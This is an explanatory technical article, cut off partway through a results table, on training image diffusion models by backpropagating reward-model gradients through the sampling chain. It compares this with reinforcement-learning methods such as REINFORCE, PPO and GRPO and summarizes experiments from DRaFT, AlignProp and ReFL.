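# Backpropagating through differentiable reward models instead of reinforcement learning

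## What does it mean to backpropagate through a reward model?

Image generators and language models are neural networks that developers first train to imitate a very large collection of pictures or text. Much of that material is not what users want, so developers usually add a second stage of training that moves the model towards outputs people prefer. This stage requires a measure of human preference that a computer can optimize. The usual choice is a reward model, a separate neural network that takes a prompt and an output and scores the output with a single number.

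Backpropagation is the algorithm that trains practically all neural networks. It computes how a network's output would change with a small change in anything that went into the calculation, normally the network's own weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. But we can also hold a reward model's weights fixed and compute how fast its score rises or falls as each pixel of the image changes. These rates make up the reward gradient. Backpropagating through a reward model means carrying this gradient back through the operations that produced the image and into the generator's weights, then moving those weights in the direction that raises the score. Reinforcement learning, the standard tool for the second stage, uses only the score and not its gradient.

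### How a reward model learns from comparisons

People find it easier to say which of two pictures is better than to give each one a mark, and their comparisons tend to be more reliable too. So reward models learn from pairs. The Bradley–Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952, turns two scores into a probability. For a prompt $c$ and two outputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$P(x \text{ preferred to } x') = \sigma\big(r_\phi(c,x) - r_\phi(c,x')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

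where $r_\phi$ is the reward model and $\phi$ stands for its weights. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%. Given a dataset of pairs in which people preferred $x^+$ to $x^-$, training minimizes the pairwise logistic loss

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(c,x^+) - r_\phi(c,x^-)\big)\Big].$$

The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the choices people made. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this "logistic regression on reward differences". Intuitively, training shifts the predicted win probabilities until they match the win rates in the human data, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains.

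*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early general-purpose reward model for images. Annotators ranked between four and nine images for each of 8,878 prompts, which yielded 136,892 compared pairs. The model was built from BLIP, a pretrained network that relates images to text, with a small network added on top that outputs one number. On held-out comparisons it picked the human favourite 65.1% of the time, compared with 54.8% for CLIP score, a common measure of how well an image matches its caption. Individual annotators agreed with one another on only 65.3% of pairs, so a reward model can disagree with the human choice in about a third of comparisons and still be about as good as a single annotator.

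The method is nearly the same for text. The network is a transformer like those used in language models. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard practice of using the network's output at the last token of the response as the score and discarding the outputs at all other positions.

Only differences between scores enter the loss. Adding 100 to the score of every output for a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so the raw number has no absolute meaning. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore treats a reward model as a proxy, which developers should check by its accuracy on new pairs and by downstream results. The arbitrary constant doesn't affect the reward gradient, because its derivative is zero, but it matters a lot for methods that multiply by the score itself.

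### Why reinforcement learning stops at the score

Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual loop, in which the generator produces a batch of outputs, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer takes a gradient step that makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. The score can come from any source, such as the result of a board game, a robot's distance from its goal, or the fraction of unit tests that a program passes. None of these has a derivative that anyone can compute, and reinforcement learning developed around problems like them.

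When developers began to train language models on human feedback, they had good reason to use reinforcement learning, because a language model outputs discrete tokens and sampling a token has no useful derivative. For images, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) argue in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* that many rewards are differentiable, or have a differentiable approximation, and that reinforcement learning then discards useful information. The size of the gradient gives a rough idea of how much. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, and a single backward pass through the reward model gives the derivative of the score with respect to each of them, whereas the score itself is only one number.

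Training requires a good estimate of how the average reward changes with the generator's weights, and having more numbers does not guarantee one. There are two quite different ways to get this estimate.

### Two estimates of one gradient

Let $\theta$ be the generator's weights, $p(x;\theta)$ the distribution of its outputs, and $r(x)$ the reward, leaving the prompt out of the notation. The aim is to raise the expected reward

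$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x;\theta)}\,[\,r(x)\,].$$

In this objective, the weights $\theta$ determine how likely each output is but do not appear in $r$. Summing over every possible image is infeasible, so the gradient $\nabla_\theta J$ has to be estimated from samples. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) surveys the ways of doing this, which have a long history in queueing theory and option pricing as well as in machine learning. It divides them into methods that differentiate the probability distribution and methods that differentiate the path from the weights to the reward.

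Differentiating the distribution gives the score-function gradient. The derivation takes one line, and its only trick is the identity $\nabla_\theta \log p = \nabla_\theta p \,/\, p$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \int r(x)\,\nabla_\theta p(x;\theta)\,dx = \int p(x;\theta)\,r(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(x;\theta)\,dx = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(x;\theta)\,\big].$$

The last expression is an average over samples, so a program can estimate it. Draw an output, compute the direction in weight space that would make this same output more likely, and multiply that direction by the reward. Outputs with high rewards pull hard, outputs with negative rewards push away. (The name is unfortunate here. "Score function" is the statisticians' term for $\nabla_\theta \log p$ and has nothing to do with a reward model's score.)

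The method needs to compute and differentiate a log-probability, but it needs only the value of the reward, so $r$ may be discontinuous, a black box, or a person's rating. It works for both discrete and continuous outputs. It also relies on some technical conditions that rarely cause trouble in machine learning, but the estimator can be badly wrong when they fail. Mohamed and colleagues give the example of a uniform distribution between 0 and $\theta$ with reward $x$. The true gradient of the expected reward is $\tfrac12$, but the estimator returns $-\tfrac12$ on average because it doesn't account for $\theta$ moving the edge of the region that samples come from.

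One modification is almost universal. The average of $\nabla_\theta \log p$ over samples is exactly zero, so subtracting any constant $\beta$ from the reward leaves the expected gradient as it was:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,(r(x)-\beta)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(x;\theta)\,\big].$$

The constant is a baseline that reduces noise. A common choice is the average reward. Subtracting it also removes the arbitrary offset that the pairwise loss leaves in a reward model's scores.

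Differentiating the path gives the pathwise gradient, also known as the reparameterization trick. Suppose a program can produce the output by drawing noise $\epsilon$ from some fixed distribution and passing it through a function of the noise and the weights, $x = g(\epsilon,\theta)$. The randomness then no longer depends on $\theta$, the derivative can move inside the average, and the chain rule does the rest:

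$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[\,\nabla_x r(x)\;\nabla_\theta\, g(\epsilon,\theta)\,\big], \qquad x = g(\epsilon,\theta).$$

The first factor is the reward gradient. The second describes how this particular output would change if the weights changed and the noise stayed fixed. The method requires a differentiable reward and a differentiable sampler. It does not require a formula for the probability of $x$, which is useful because many large generators have no such formula that anyone can evaluate. He and Wu (2026), in *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation*, call the method the default for continuous variables because it is unbiased, usually has low variance and works with a single sample.

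### A worked example

A small example that can be calculated by hand shows the difference in noise. Suppose the generator has a single weight $\theta$ and produces one number, $x = \theta + \epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. The reward is $-(x-3)^2$, so the best output is 3. The expected reward is $-(\theta-3)^2 - 1$. At the starting point, $\theta = 0$, the expected reward is $-10$ and its derivative is 6, so increasing $\theta$ raises it.

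Because $x$ moves one for one with $\theta$, the pathwise estimate from one sample is the slope of the reward at $x$, which is $-2(x-3) = 6 - 2\epsilon$. This estimate has mean 6 and variance 4, so nearly every sample gives the right sign.

For the score-function estimate, $\nabla_\theta \log p$ is $\epsilon$, and the estimate is $-(\epsilon-3)^2\,\epsilon$. The mean is again 6, but the variance is 222, mostly because the reward is never positive. A draw of $\epsilon = 1$ gives $x = 1$, a good outcome for this generator, with a reward of $-4$. The estimate for that sample is also $-4$, which points away from 3. The average is correct only because it includes worse samples, such as $\epsilon = -1$, which has a reward of $-16$ and an estimate of $+16$. If we subtract the mean reward of $-10$, the good and bad draws each contribute $+6$, and the variance falls to 82. Subtracting the best constant,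 $-12$, only lowers it to 78.

Now let the generator have 100 weights and produce 100 numbers, each independent and each with the same target, and let the reward be the sum of the 100 separate rewards. This is a little closer to an image. The variances, for each single weight, become:

| Estimator | 1 coordinate | 100 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Score-function, no baseline | 222 | 1,007,844 |
| Score-function, mean reward subtracted | 82 | 3,844 |
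| Pathwise | 4 | 4 |

The pathwise figure does not change because the derivative of the total reward with respect to the first weight contains only the first coordinate's term. The other 99 terms do not depend on that weight. The score-function estimate instead multiplies the noise in the first coordinate by the reward of the whole output, which includes variation from the 99 other coordinates. Each of their rewards has variance 38, so together they add $99 \times 38 = 3{,}762$ to the original variance of 82, which makes 3,844. The added noise averages out to zero over many samples, so the estimate is still correct on average, but a single sample has a standard deviation of 62 around a true value of 6. One would have to average 961 score-function samples to match the precision of one pathwise sample.

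Mohamed and colleagues make the same point in general terms. When the reward is a sum of $D$ terms, the variance of the plain score-function estimate grows like $D^2$, as their simulation with a linear reward shows. In the table, the baseline reduces this to roughly linear growth. They also compared the estimators on a small real-data problem, Bayesian logistic regression on breast cancer records with 31 features. At equal settings, the pathwise version had much lower variance and converged faster. With five samples per step, the score-function version needed a learning rate ten times smaller to avoid diverging.

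The pathwise gradient can also have the higher variance, because its variance depends on how steep the reward is, while that of the score-function estimate depends on how large the reward is. With reward $\cos(10x)$, which has amplitude 1 and a slope between $-10$ and 10, the same one-number generator gives a pathwise variance of about 50 and a score-function variance of about 0.5. Mohamed and colleagues found the same kind of reversal with sharply peaked and rapidly oscillating functions. For a reward model, the comparison depends on how smoothly its score varies as the image changes. The pairwise loss does not enforce smoothness, since it is computed from the scores alone and not their slopes.

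Both estimators are unbiased, so with enough samples they agree on the gradient of the objective $J$ at every point. They therefore lead towards the same peaks, including any that exist only because of errors in the reward model. They differ in noise, in the compute they need, and in what they require of the reward and the sampler. The gradients agree only for the exact versions of both methods. Cutting the gradient off partway through the sampler, for instance, is faster but loses this equivalence.

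### Text: a chain of discrete choices

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step the network takes the prompt and everything written so far and outputs its logits, one unnormalized number for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again, until it draws a special token that ends the response. The probabilities change smoothly with the network's weights, but after a small change in the weights, the same random numbers give either the same token or a completely different one. He and Wu prove that for the common discrete distributions no pathwise formula can be exact for every differentiable reward.

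The score-function gradient, on the other hand, fits this kind of generator very well. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, all of which the model computes anyway, so the log-probability is a plain sum. Writing $y_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $\pi_\theta$ for the language model (the "policy", in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning), the gradient becomes

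$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,(r(y)-\beta)\,\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid c,\, y_{<t})\,\Big].$$

This is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Policy-gradient methods, the family of reinforcement learning algorithms generally used for this job, developed from it. In its simplest form, REINFORCE gives every token of a response the same weight, whether or not the token was useful, which is the 100-coordinate problem again. Much of the later work has gone into better baselines. Leave-one-out, which Lambert describes, samples several responses to the same prompt and uses the average reward of the others as each response's baseline. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. If four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the last has a baseline of 2 and an advantage of 4. The estimate stays unbiased because a response's own reward does not enter its baseline.

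Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, is the algorithm behind the early successes of training on human feedback. It addresses a practical problem. Generating responses is expensive, so developers would like to take several gradient steps on each batch, but after the first step the responses come from a slightly outdated model. PPO corrects for this by weighting each token with the ratio $\rho$ of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that generated it. If that ratio strays far from 1, the correction can produce destructively large updates, so PPO clips it. For an advantage $A$ and a small margin $\delta$, it maximizes

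$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\delta,\,1+\delta)\,A\big).$$

With $\delta = 0.2$, raising a good token's probability above 1.2 times its previous value brings no further gain. PPO also trains a value network, which predicts the eventual reward from a partial response, and uses these predictions to compute a separate advantage for each token. This requires keeping four large networks in memory: the model being trained, the reward model, the value network, and a frozen copy of the original model. The frozen copy is used to compute the KL penalty, which discourages the output distribution from moving away from where it started.

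Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no value network. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. In the example above, the response with a score of 6 gets an advantage of about 1.6. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and usually adds the KL penalty to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. According to the publisher Manning's summary of a chapter on these algorithms, PPO and GRPO both come close to the plain policy gradient when they take a single gradient step per batch. All of these algorithms multiply the gradient of a log-probability by a number computed from rewards, and none of them uses the derivative of the reward model.

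### Images: a chain of smooth operations

Most image generators of recent years are diffusion models. To train one, developers take a clean picture, add Gaussian noise to it, and teach a network $\epsilon_\theta$ to predict the noise that they added. Generation runs the other way. It starts from pure noise, $x_T$, and removes a little at a time. At step $t$ the current picture is a blend of image and noise in known proportions $a_t$ and $b_t$. The network predicts the noise, which gives a guess at the clean picture, $\hat{x}_0$, and the sampler blends that guess with the predicted noise again at a slightly lower noise level:

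$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)}{a_t}, \qquad x_{t-1} = a_{t-1}\,\hat{x}_0 + b_{t-1}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t).$$

This is the DDIM sampler, which Clark and colleagues ran for 50 steps on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a widely used open model. The sequence of steps from $x_T$ to the finished picture $x_0$ is the sampling chain. It consists of multiplications, additions and a neural network, all of them differentiable, and no step involves choosing among alternatives. Stable Diffusion denoises a compressed version of the picture and then produces the pixels with a decoder, which is also a neural network. The only randomness is in the starting noise, so the finished picture has the form that the pathwise gradient requires, $x_0 = g(x_T,\theta)$. The older DDPM sampler also adds some fresh noise at every step, but the pathwise gradient still applies because each step is a computed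 mean plus scaled Gaussian noise, just like $x = \theta + \epsilon$ in the worked example.

It is the score-function gradient that runs into difficulty with diffusion models. Xu and colleagues note that their sampling procedure yields no likelihood for a finished image: computing one would mean summing over every route by which the chain could have arrived there. DDPO, a reinforcement learning method for diffusion models from 2023, avoids the sum by treating each denoising step as a separate action, much as a language model's tokens are separate actions. If a step adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s_t$ around a mean $\mu_\theta$, its log-probability is simple to write down:

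$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t) = -\frac{\lVert x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t)\rVert^2}{2 s_t^2} + \text{constant}.$$

Ding and Jin (2024), in *Generative Diffusion Modeling*, give the formulas for both approaches. Written as gradients of the expected reward, they are

$$\text{pathwise:}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_x r(x_0)\,\nabla_\theta\, g(x_T,\theta)\big], \qquad \text{DDPO:}\;\; \mathbb{E}\Big[r(x_0)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\Big].$$

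The second formula needs noise in the sampling steps. With a fully deterministic sampler, $s_t$ is zero and there is no log-probability to differentiate. Flow-matching models, a newer type of image generator, normally sample deterministically. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes how Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for such models, first converts the deterministic sampler into a random one. The pathwise gradient needs no such conversion, but its factor $\nabla_\theta\, g$ is difficult to compute. The same weights act at every step of the chain, so with 50 steps the exact derivative has to run back through 50 successive evaluations of a large network.

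## How does the gradient travel back through an image model's sampling steps?

Full backpropagation treats the whole sampling chain as one very deep network and carries the gradient back through every step. Two groups did this with Stable Diffusion in 2023. Clark and colleagues named their method DRaFT (Direct Reward Fine-Tuning), and Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues introduced AlignProp in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*. Both groups made the full gradient practical to compute, but both ended up preferring to backpropagate through fewer steps.

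### One training step

A training step starts with a prompt and fresh noise, $x_T$. The sampler runs 50 DDIM steps. At each step it evaluates the denoising network twice, with and without the prompt, and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. This standard technique, called classifier-free guidance, makes images follow their prompts more closely. The last step produces a compressed image, or latent, which has 16,384 numbers for an image of 512 by 512 pixels. The decoder turns the latent into pixels. The program then shrinks the image to the size the reward model accepts, which is 224 by 224 pixels in the experiments in *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2024). Finally, the reward model scores the image.

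The program then goes through the same operations in reverse. The reward model's backward pass gives the reward gradient for the pixels, and the decoder's backward pass converts it into a derivative for each of the 16,384 latent numbers. The gradient then enters the sampling chain at its last step. At every step the program computes how the weights, as used at that step, affected the score, and adds the result to a running total. It also computes how the step's input affected the score, which it needs to continue to the preceding step. After 50 steps the total is the gradient for this picture. Clark and colleagues used 4 or 16 pictures per update and made 2,000 or 10,000 updates, depending on the scale of the experiment. The weights of the reward model and the decoder stay fixed throughout.

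### The chain rule over 50 steps

Collecting the terms of the DDIM update that contain $x_t$ gives a shorter form:

$$x_{t-1} = u_t\,x_t + w_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t), \qquad u_t = \frac{a_{t-1}}{a_t}, \quad w_t = b_{t-1} - u_t\,b_t.$$

So $x_t$ reaches the next latent by two routes, a direct one that only multiplies it by a number and one through the network. Wu and colleagues write the popular samplers in this form, with an extra noise term for those that need it. That term depends on neither the weights nor $x_t$, so it drops out of the derivatives. The Jacobian of a step, the matrix of derivatives of each output number with respect to each input number, has one part for each route:

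$$J_t = \frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial x_t} = u_t\,I + w_t\,\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)}{\partial x_t}.$$

The gradient of the reward is then a sum over steps:

$$\nabla_\theta\, r = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}\; J_1 J_2 \cdots J_{t-1}\; w_t\,\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)}{\partial \theta}.$$

The factor $\partial r/\partial x_0$ includes the decoder, and the last factor is computed with $x_t$ held fixed. The number of Jacobians in a step's term ranges from 0 for the final sampling step, $t=1$, to 49 for the first, $t=50$.

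A sampler with only two steps shows what the products contain. Multiplying out $J_1$ gives

$$\frac{d x_0}{d\theta} = w_1\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(x_1)}{\partial\theta} + u_1 w_2\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(x_2)}{\partial\theta} + w_1 w_2\,\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(x_1)}{\partial x_1}\,\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(x_2)}{\partial\theta}.$$

*LeapAlign* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same three terms for flow-matching models. The first two cover each step's direct effect on the picture. The third, which the paper calls the nested gradient, covers an indirect effect. New weights change the earlier step's output, which is the later step's input, so the network's prediction at the later step changes too. For 50 steps, the same expansion has about $10^{15}$ terms, but backpropagation never writes them out. It starts from the left with $\partial r/\partial x_0$, a row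 of 16,384 numbers, and multiplies that row by one Jacobian at a time. It does this without building the Jacobians, which would have 268 million entries each.

### Why the gradient can explode

If every Jacobian lengthened the gradient by 10%, the term for the first sampling step would grow by a factor of 107 over its 49 multiplications. At 20%, the factor would be about 7,600. If every Jacobian shortened the gradient by 10%, less than 1% of it would be left. Recurrent neural networks, which also apply the same weights repeatedly, have long had this problem. For flow-matching models, which predict a velocity $v_\theta$ instead of noise, *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the Jacobian for a step of size $h$ as $I - h\,\partial v_\theta/\partial x$. Products of these matrices can also grow or shrink exponentially with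 the number of steps.

The gradient's growth comes from the route through the network. Along the direct route, the factors $u_1 u_2 \cdots u_{t-1}$ cancel down to $1/a_{t-1}$ (the finished picture has $a_0 = 1$), which the noise schedule fixes in advance. The network's derivatives have no such limit. Wu and colleagues tested this by blocking the gradient at the network's input, so that it could travel back only by the direct route. The block eliminated the rapid growth in the gradient's length that otherwise appeared once it passed through 15 or more steps.

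An exploding gradient can still be accurate, since a tiny change in the weights may change the picture a lot through its effect on the early steps. But a gradient describes a function only near the current point, and the steeper and more irregular the function, the smaller the region in which that description holds. An ordinary update can easily step outside this region. The gradient also becomes noisier, because the steepness that drives a pathwise gradient's variance now comes from the whole sampling chain as well as the reward model. The low variance in the previous section's one-number example therefore may not hold for a sampler with 50 steps.

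### Fitting the chain into memory

To differentiate a network layer, the program needs the layer's activations, which are the values that went through it on the forward pass. Plain backpropagation stores the activations of every layer at every sampling step until the backward pass has used them. Prabhudesai and colleagues start from the 20 GB that ordinary training of Stable Diffusion takes with one image at a time, which comes to about 1 TB for 50 chained steps. The figure is rough because the weights and the optimizer's records need storing only once, but Wallace, Gokul and colleagues (2023) also arrive at nearly a terabyte for 50 steps in *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance*.

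The first saving comes from LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A linear layer that computed $h = Wx$ now computes

$$h = Wx + BAx,$$

where $A$ maps the input down to a few numbers and $B$ maps those back up. For a layer with 1,280 inputs and 1,280 outputs, $W$ has about 1.6 million entries. With 8 numbers in the middle, the size Clark and colleagues used in their smaller experiments, $A$ and $B$ together have 20,480. The product $BA$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained model. Frozen weights need no gradients and no optimizer records. AlignProp trains about 800,000 numbers this way instead of 800 million, and Prabhudesai and colleagues report that this halves the memory to about 500 GB.

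Gradient checkpointing saves far more memory. On the forward pass, the program stores only the latent that enters each denoising step and discards the activations. When the backward pass reaches a step, the program runs the network again on the stored latent to recreate that step's activations, then discards them after use, so it never holds more than one step's activations at a time. The 50 stored latents take up only about 3 MB per picture in 32-bit precision. Adding checkpointing cut AlignProp's memory use to about 15 GB, and full backpropagation fitted on a single GPU.

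| Setup (AlignProp, 50 steps) | Approximate memory |
|---|---|
| All weights trained, all activations stored | 1 TB |
| LoRA | 500 GB |
| LoRA and gradient checkpointing | 15 GB |

Checkpointing requires a second forward pass through every step. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate that this about doubles the computation in a training step. Wallace and colleagues give a much higher estimate, in which checkpointing makes the backward pass take 50 times as much computation, but they assume that memory can't grow with the number of steps. A program that kept only the starting noise would have to rerun the chain from the beginning to recover each latent, which would add 1,225 steps in total, but storing the latents avoids these reruns and takes 3 MB.

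Larger models have made the problem harder again. FLUX.1-dev, a flow-matching model that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned, has 12 billion parameters, about 15 times as many as the network in Stable Diffusion. They consider storing the activations of all its steps prohibitive. Checkpointing would still reduce the number of activations stored, but the program would have to run this large network forwards twice and backwards once for every step. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) describes DRaFT's full gradient as unbiased but as needing a prohibitive amount of memory at scale. The method in *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning* (2026) avoids the long backward pass by computing the reward gradient only at the finished picture and training the network by regression to follow that gradient from noisier states.

 

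### What the complete gradient did in 2023

Clark and colleagues trained an image model with Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2), a reward model made from CLIP and a large set of human comparisons. Backpropagating through all 50 sampling steps raised the average score on test prompts from 0.2695 to 0.3033 after 10,000 updates. None of the untuned image models in their comparison scored above 0.2786. But backpropagating through only the last step raised the average to 0.3467 in the same number of updates, with less computation per update. These scores come from the reward model used in training, so they measure how well the optimization worked, not how good the pictures were.

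Three measurements suggest why backpropagating through more sampling steps did worse. The first is the gradient's norm, which grew with the number of steps.

Clipping is a standard remedy that scales down any gradient larger than a set limit to that limit. Clark and colleagues tried seven limits between 0.001 and 1,000, this time with PickScore, another reward model trained on human preferences. With the 50-step gradient, the tightest limit helped substantially and the loosest hindered training, but the limit made almost no difference with the one-step gradient. The optimizer probably explains this difference. AdamW divides its updates by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so shrinking all gradients by the same factor changes very little. A tight limit helps when a few gradients are enormous, because it stops them from dominating that average. Even with clipping, the 50-step gradient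 did not perform as well as gradients through fewer steps.

Clark and colleagues also measured the angle between the one-step gradient and gradients backpropagated through more steps. Beyond 30 steps the two were nearly perpendicular, even though the one-step gradient is the first term of the sum that makes up the other. The gradients through more steps are also much larger, so the terms from earlier sampling steps probably outweigh the first term. If those terms add up to a vector 50 times as long as the one-step gradient and perpendicular to it, the angle is about 89 degrees.

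Wu and colleagues had less success with the complete gradient. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, training through all the steps failed unless they blocked the path through the network's input. They clipped the gradient at 0.1, a limit 100 times higher than the one that worked best for DRaFT, which may account for part of the difference. Prabhudesai and colleagues had a different problem. Within two epochs, their model was producing the same image for every prompt.

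### Changing the noise instead of the weights

The gradient can be put to use anywhere along the chain. DOODL, the method of Wallace and colleagues, leaves the weights alone and adjusts the starting noise $x_T$ until the finished picture scores well. Its gradient is a single product of all 50 Jacobians, with no sum over steps:

$$\nabla_{x_T} r = \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}\,J_1 J_2 \cdots J_T.$$

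To save memory, Wallace and colleagues used EDICT, a sampler that keeps two latents and uses each to update the other. Every step of EDICT can be reversed exactly, so the program recomputes earlier latents from later ones instead of storing them. Prabhudesai and colleagues tried EDICT in AlignProp and found it about twice as slow as checkpointing, with lower rewards. To guard against large gradients in DOODL, Wallace and colleagues clipped each gradient component at 0.001. When steering pictures towards their prompts, they also used a step size of 0.1, compared with 30 for a method that estimates the finished picture in one step. They attribute the difference partly to gradients growing through repeated applications of the network.

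Human judges preferred pictures that DOODL had optimized for attractiveness over the originals, 58% to 31%. Against the method that needs less computation, the result was close to even, 48% to 45%. The larger drawback is that DOODL has to repeat the optimization for every picture. In the version that Clark and colleagues ran as a baseline, with 20 updates per image, generation took about 60 times as long as normal. DRaFT computes its gradients only during training, so the trained model generates pictures at the usual speed.

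### Which rewards have a usable gradient

Backpropagation requires a reward that changes smoothly with the pixels. Preference scorers qualify because they are neural networks from end to end. Most scorers in the 2023 experiments build on CLIP, but Liang and colleagues also trained successfully with HPSv3, which builds on a larger vision-language model.

Networks made for other purposes can also serve as reward models. OWL-ViT is an object detector that takes a text query and returns boxes with confidence scores. Prabhudesai and colleagues gave it the query "books" and used one minus its confidence as the reward, which taught the image model to leave out books that the prompt had asked for. Clark and colleagues used the same detector to remove people from pictures of a farmers' market and to add strawberries to bowls of fruit. They also used a standard image classifier to reward pictures of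 mice and other animals for being classified as cats. The image model mostly kept the animals' shapes and gave them cat-like textures, which was enough for the classifier to label them cats, though a person would not.

A reward can also be a plain formula. Wu and colleagues trained for symmetry by comparing each picture with its mirror image, pixel by pixel. JPEG compression is harder to use as a reward because the usual software libraries don't provide derivatives. Clark and colleagues rewrote the compression and decompression in a differentiable form and penalized the difference between a picture and its compressed copy. The model learned to produce simple subjects on plain backgrounds. Prabhudesai and colleagues instead trained a CLIP network to predict the compression reward, then differentiated the network.

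A count has no useful gradient. Suppose a program counts an apple whenever a detector's confidence exceeds 0.5. Raising the confidence from 0.30 to 0.45 is progress towards another apple, but the count doesn't change, so its derivative is zero. At 0.5 the count jumps and has no derivative. A rule that checks whether the lettering in a picture matches the requested text has the same problem. Developers can sometimes use the underlying smooth quantity instead, such as the detector's confidence. Otherwise they have to train a network to imitate the rule. Liang and colleagues leave such rewards to future work and suggest a differentiable value model as one possibility. A person's judgment of a picture has no derivative either, and a preference reward model is a network trained to approximate it.

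## How many sampling steps should the gradient pass through?

A training program can run all 50 sampling steps and still carry the gradient back through only some of them. The truncation length $K$ is the number of final steps that the gradient passes through. Truncating keeps the first $K$ terms of the sum over steps and drops the rest:

$$g_K=\sum_{t=1}^{K}\frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}\;J_1\cdots J_{t-1}\;w_t\,\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)}{\partial\theta}.$$

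With $K=50$ this is the full gradient. With a smaller $K$, the program treats the latent $x_K$ as fixed data, even though the same weights produced it. This biases the estimate, and averaging over more pictures doesn't remove the bias. Researchers accept this because long chains take a lot of memory and compute and make the gradient explode, but they have disagreed about how short the chain should be.

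### One loop, two choices

Clark and colleagues fit several methods into a single algorithm. The program draws a prompt and some noise and starts denoising. At a chosen step it applies a stop-gradient, an operation that passes a value forward unchanged and blocks the gradient on the way back. From there it can continue to the finished picture, or it can leave the loop early and use the network's current guess at the clean picture, $\hat{x}_0$. The reward model scores the result, and the weights move uphill:

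$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta\, r(x_0,c),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. (The published algorithm has a minus sign here, which would lower the reward.) The methods differ in where they block the gradient and in whether they leave early.

ReFL, or Reward Feedback Learning, leaves early. Xu and colleagues introduced it together with ImageReward. Their program runs a 40-step sampler without gradients, stops at a random step among the last ten, evaluates the network once with gradients switched on, and jumps straight to $\hat{x}_0$. Only that one evaluation carries a gradient, so the formula is short:

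$$\nabla_\theta\, r = -\frac{b_t}{a_t}\;\frac{\partial r}{\partial \hat{x}_0}\;\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)}{\partial\theta}.$$

The noise-to-image ratio $b_t/a_t$ is larger at noisier steps, so earlier exits have more weight in training than later ones.

Xu and colleagues chose the range of ten steps after observing how scores change during sampling. They generated pictures from several random seeds using one prompt for a landscape photograph, and scored the one-jump guess at every step. All the guesses scored badly up to step 15. The better pictures began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, and after step 30 the scores generally separated good pictures from bad ones. A jump from a very noisy latent gives a blurry picture, unlike the pictures people ranked to train the reward model.

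ReFL also has two safeguards. The first is that the loss passes the reward through a ReLU, which replaces negative inputs with zero. The paper gives neither a sign nor an offset, but the loss has to fall as the reward rises, so it is presumably $\max(0,\,m-r)$ for some threshold $m$. A picture that scores above $m$ then has no influence on the weights. The second safeguard is the ordinary denoising loss on captioned pictures, which takes up half of every batch of 128 and keeps the model close to its original training.

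People preferred the ReFL model to Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 58.8% of comparisons on 466 prompts from real users, and in 58.5% on 90 deliberately difficult prompts. A model fine-tuned on a filtered dataset was preferred to Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 55.2% of comparisons on the user prompts. Two methods that used the reward model's scores to select or weight training pictures did no better than the original model.

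### Only the last few steps

DRaFT-$K$ always runs to the finished picture and blocks the gradient at $x_K$. If ReFL's random range shrinks to the last step alone, the two methods coincide, because the final sampling step is itself a jump to $\hat{x}_0$. Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 for 10,000 updates at each of five lengths:

| Method | Average HPSv2 on test prompts |
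|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0.270 |
| DRaFT, $K=50$ | 0.303 |
| DRaFT, $K=30$ | 0.312 |
| DRaFT, $K=10$ | 0.343 |
| DRaFT, $K=5$ | 0.350 |
| DRaFT, $K=1$ | 0.347 |
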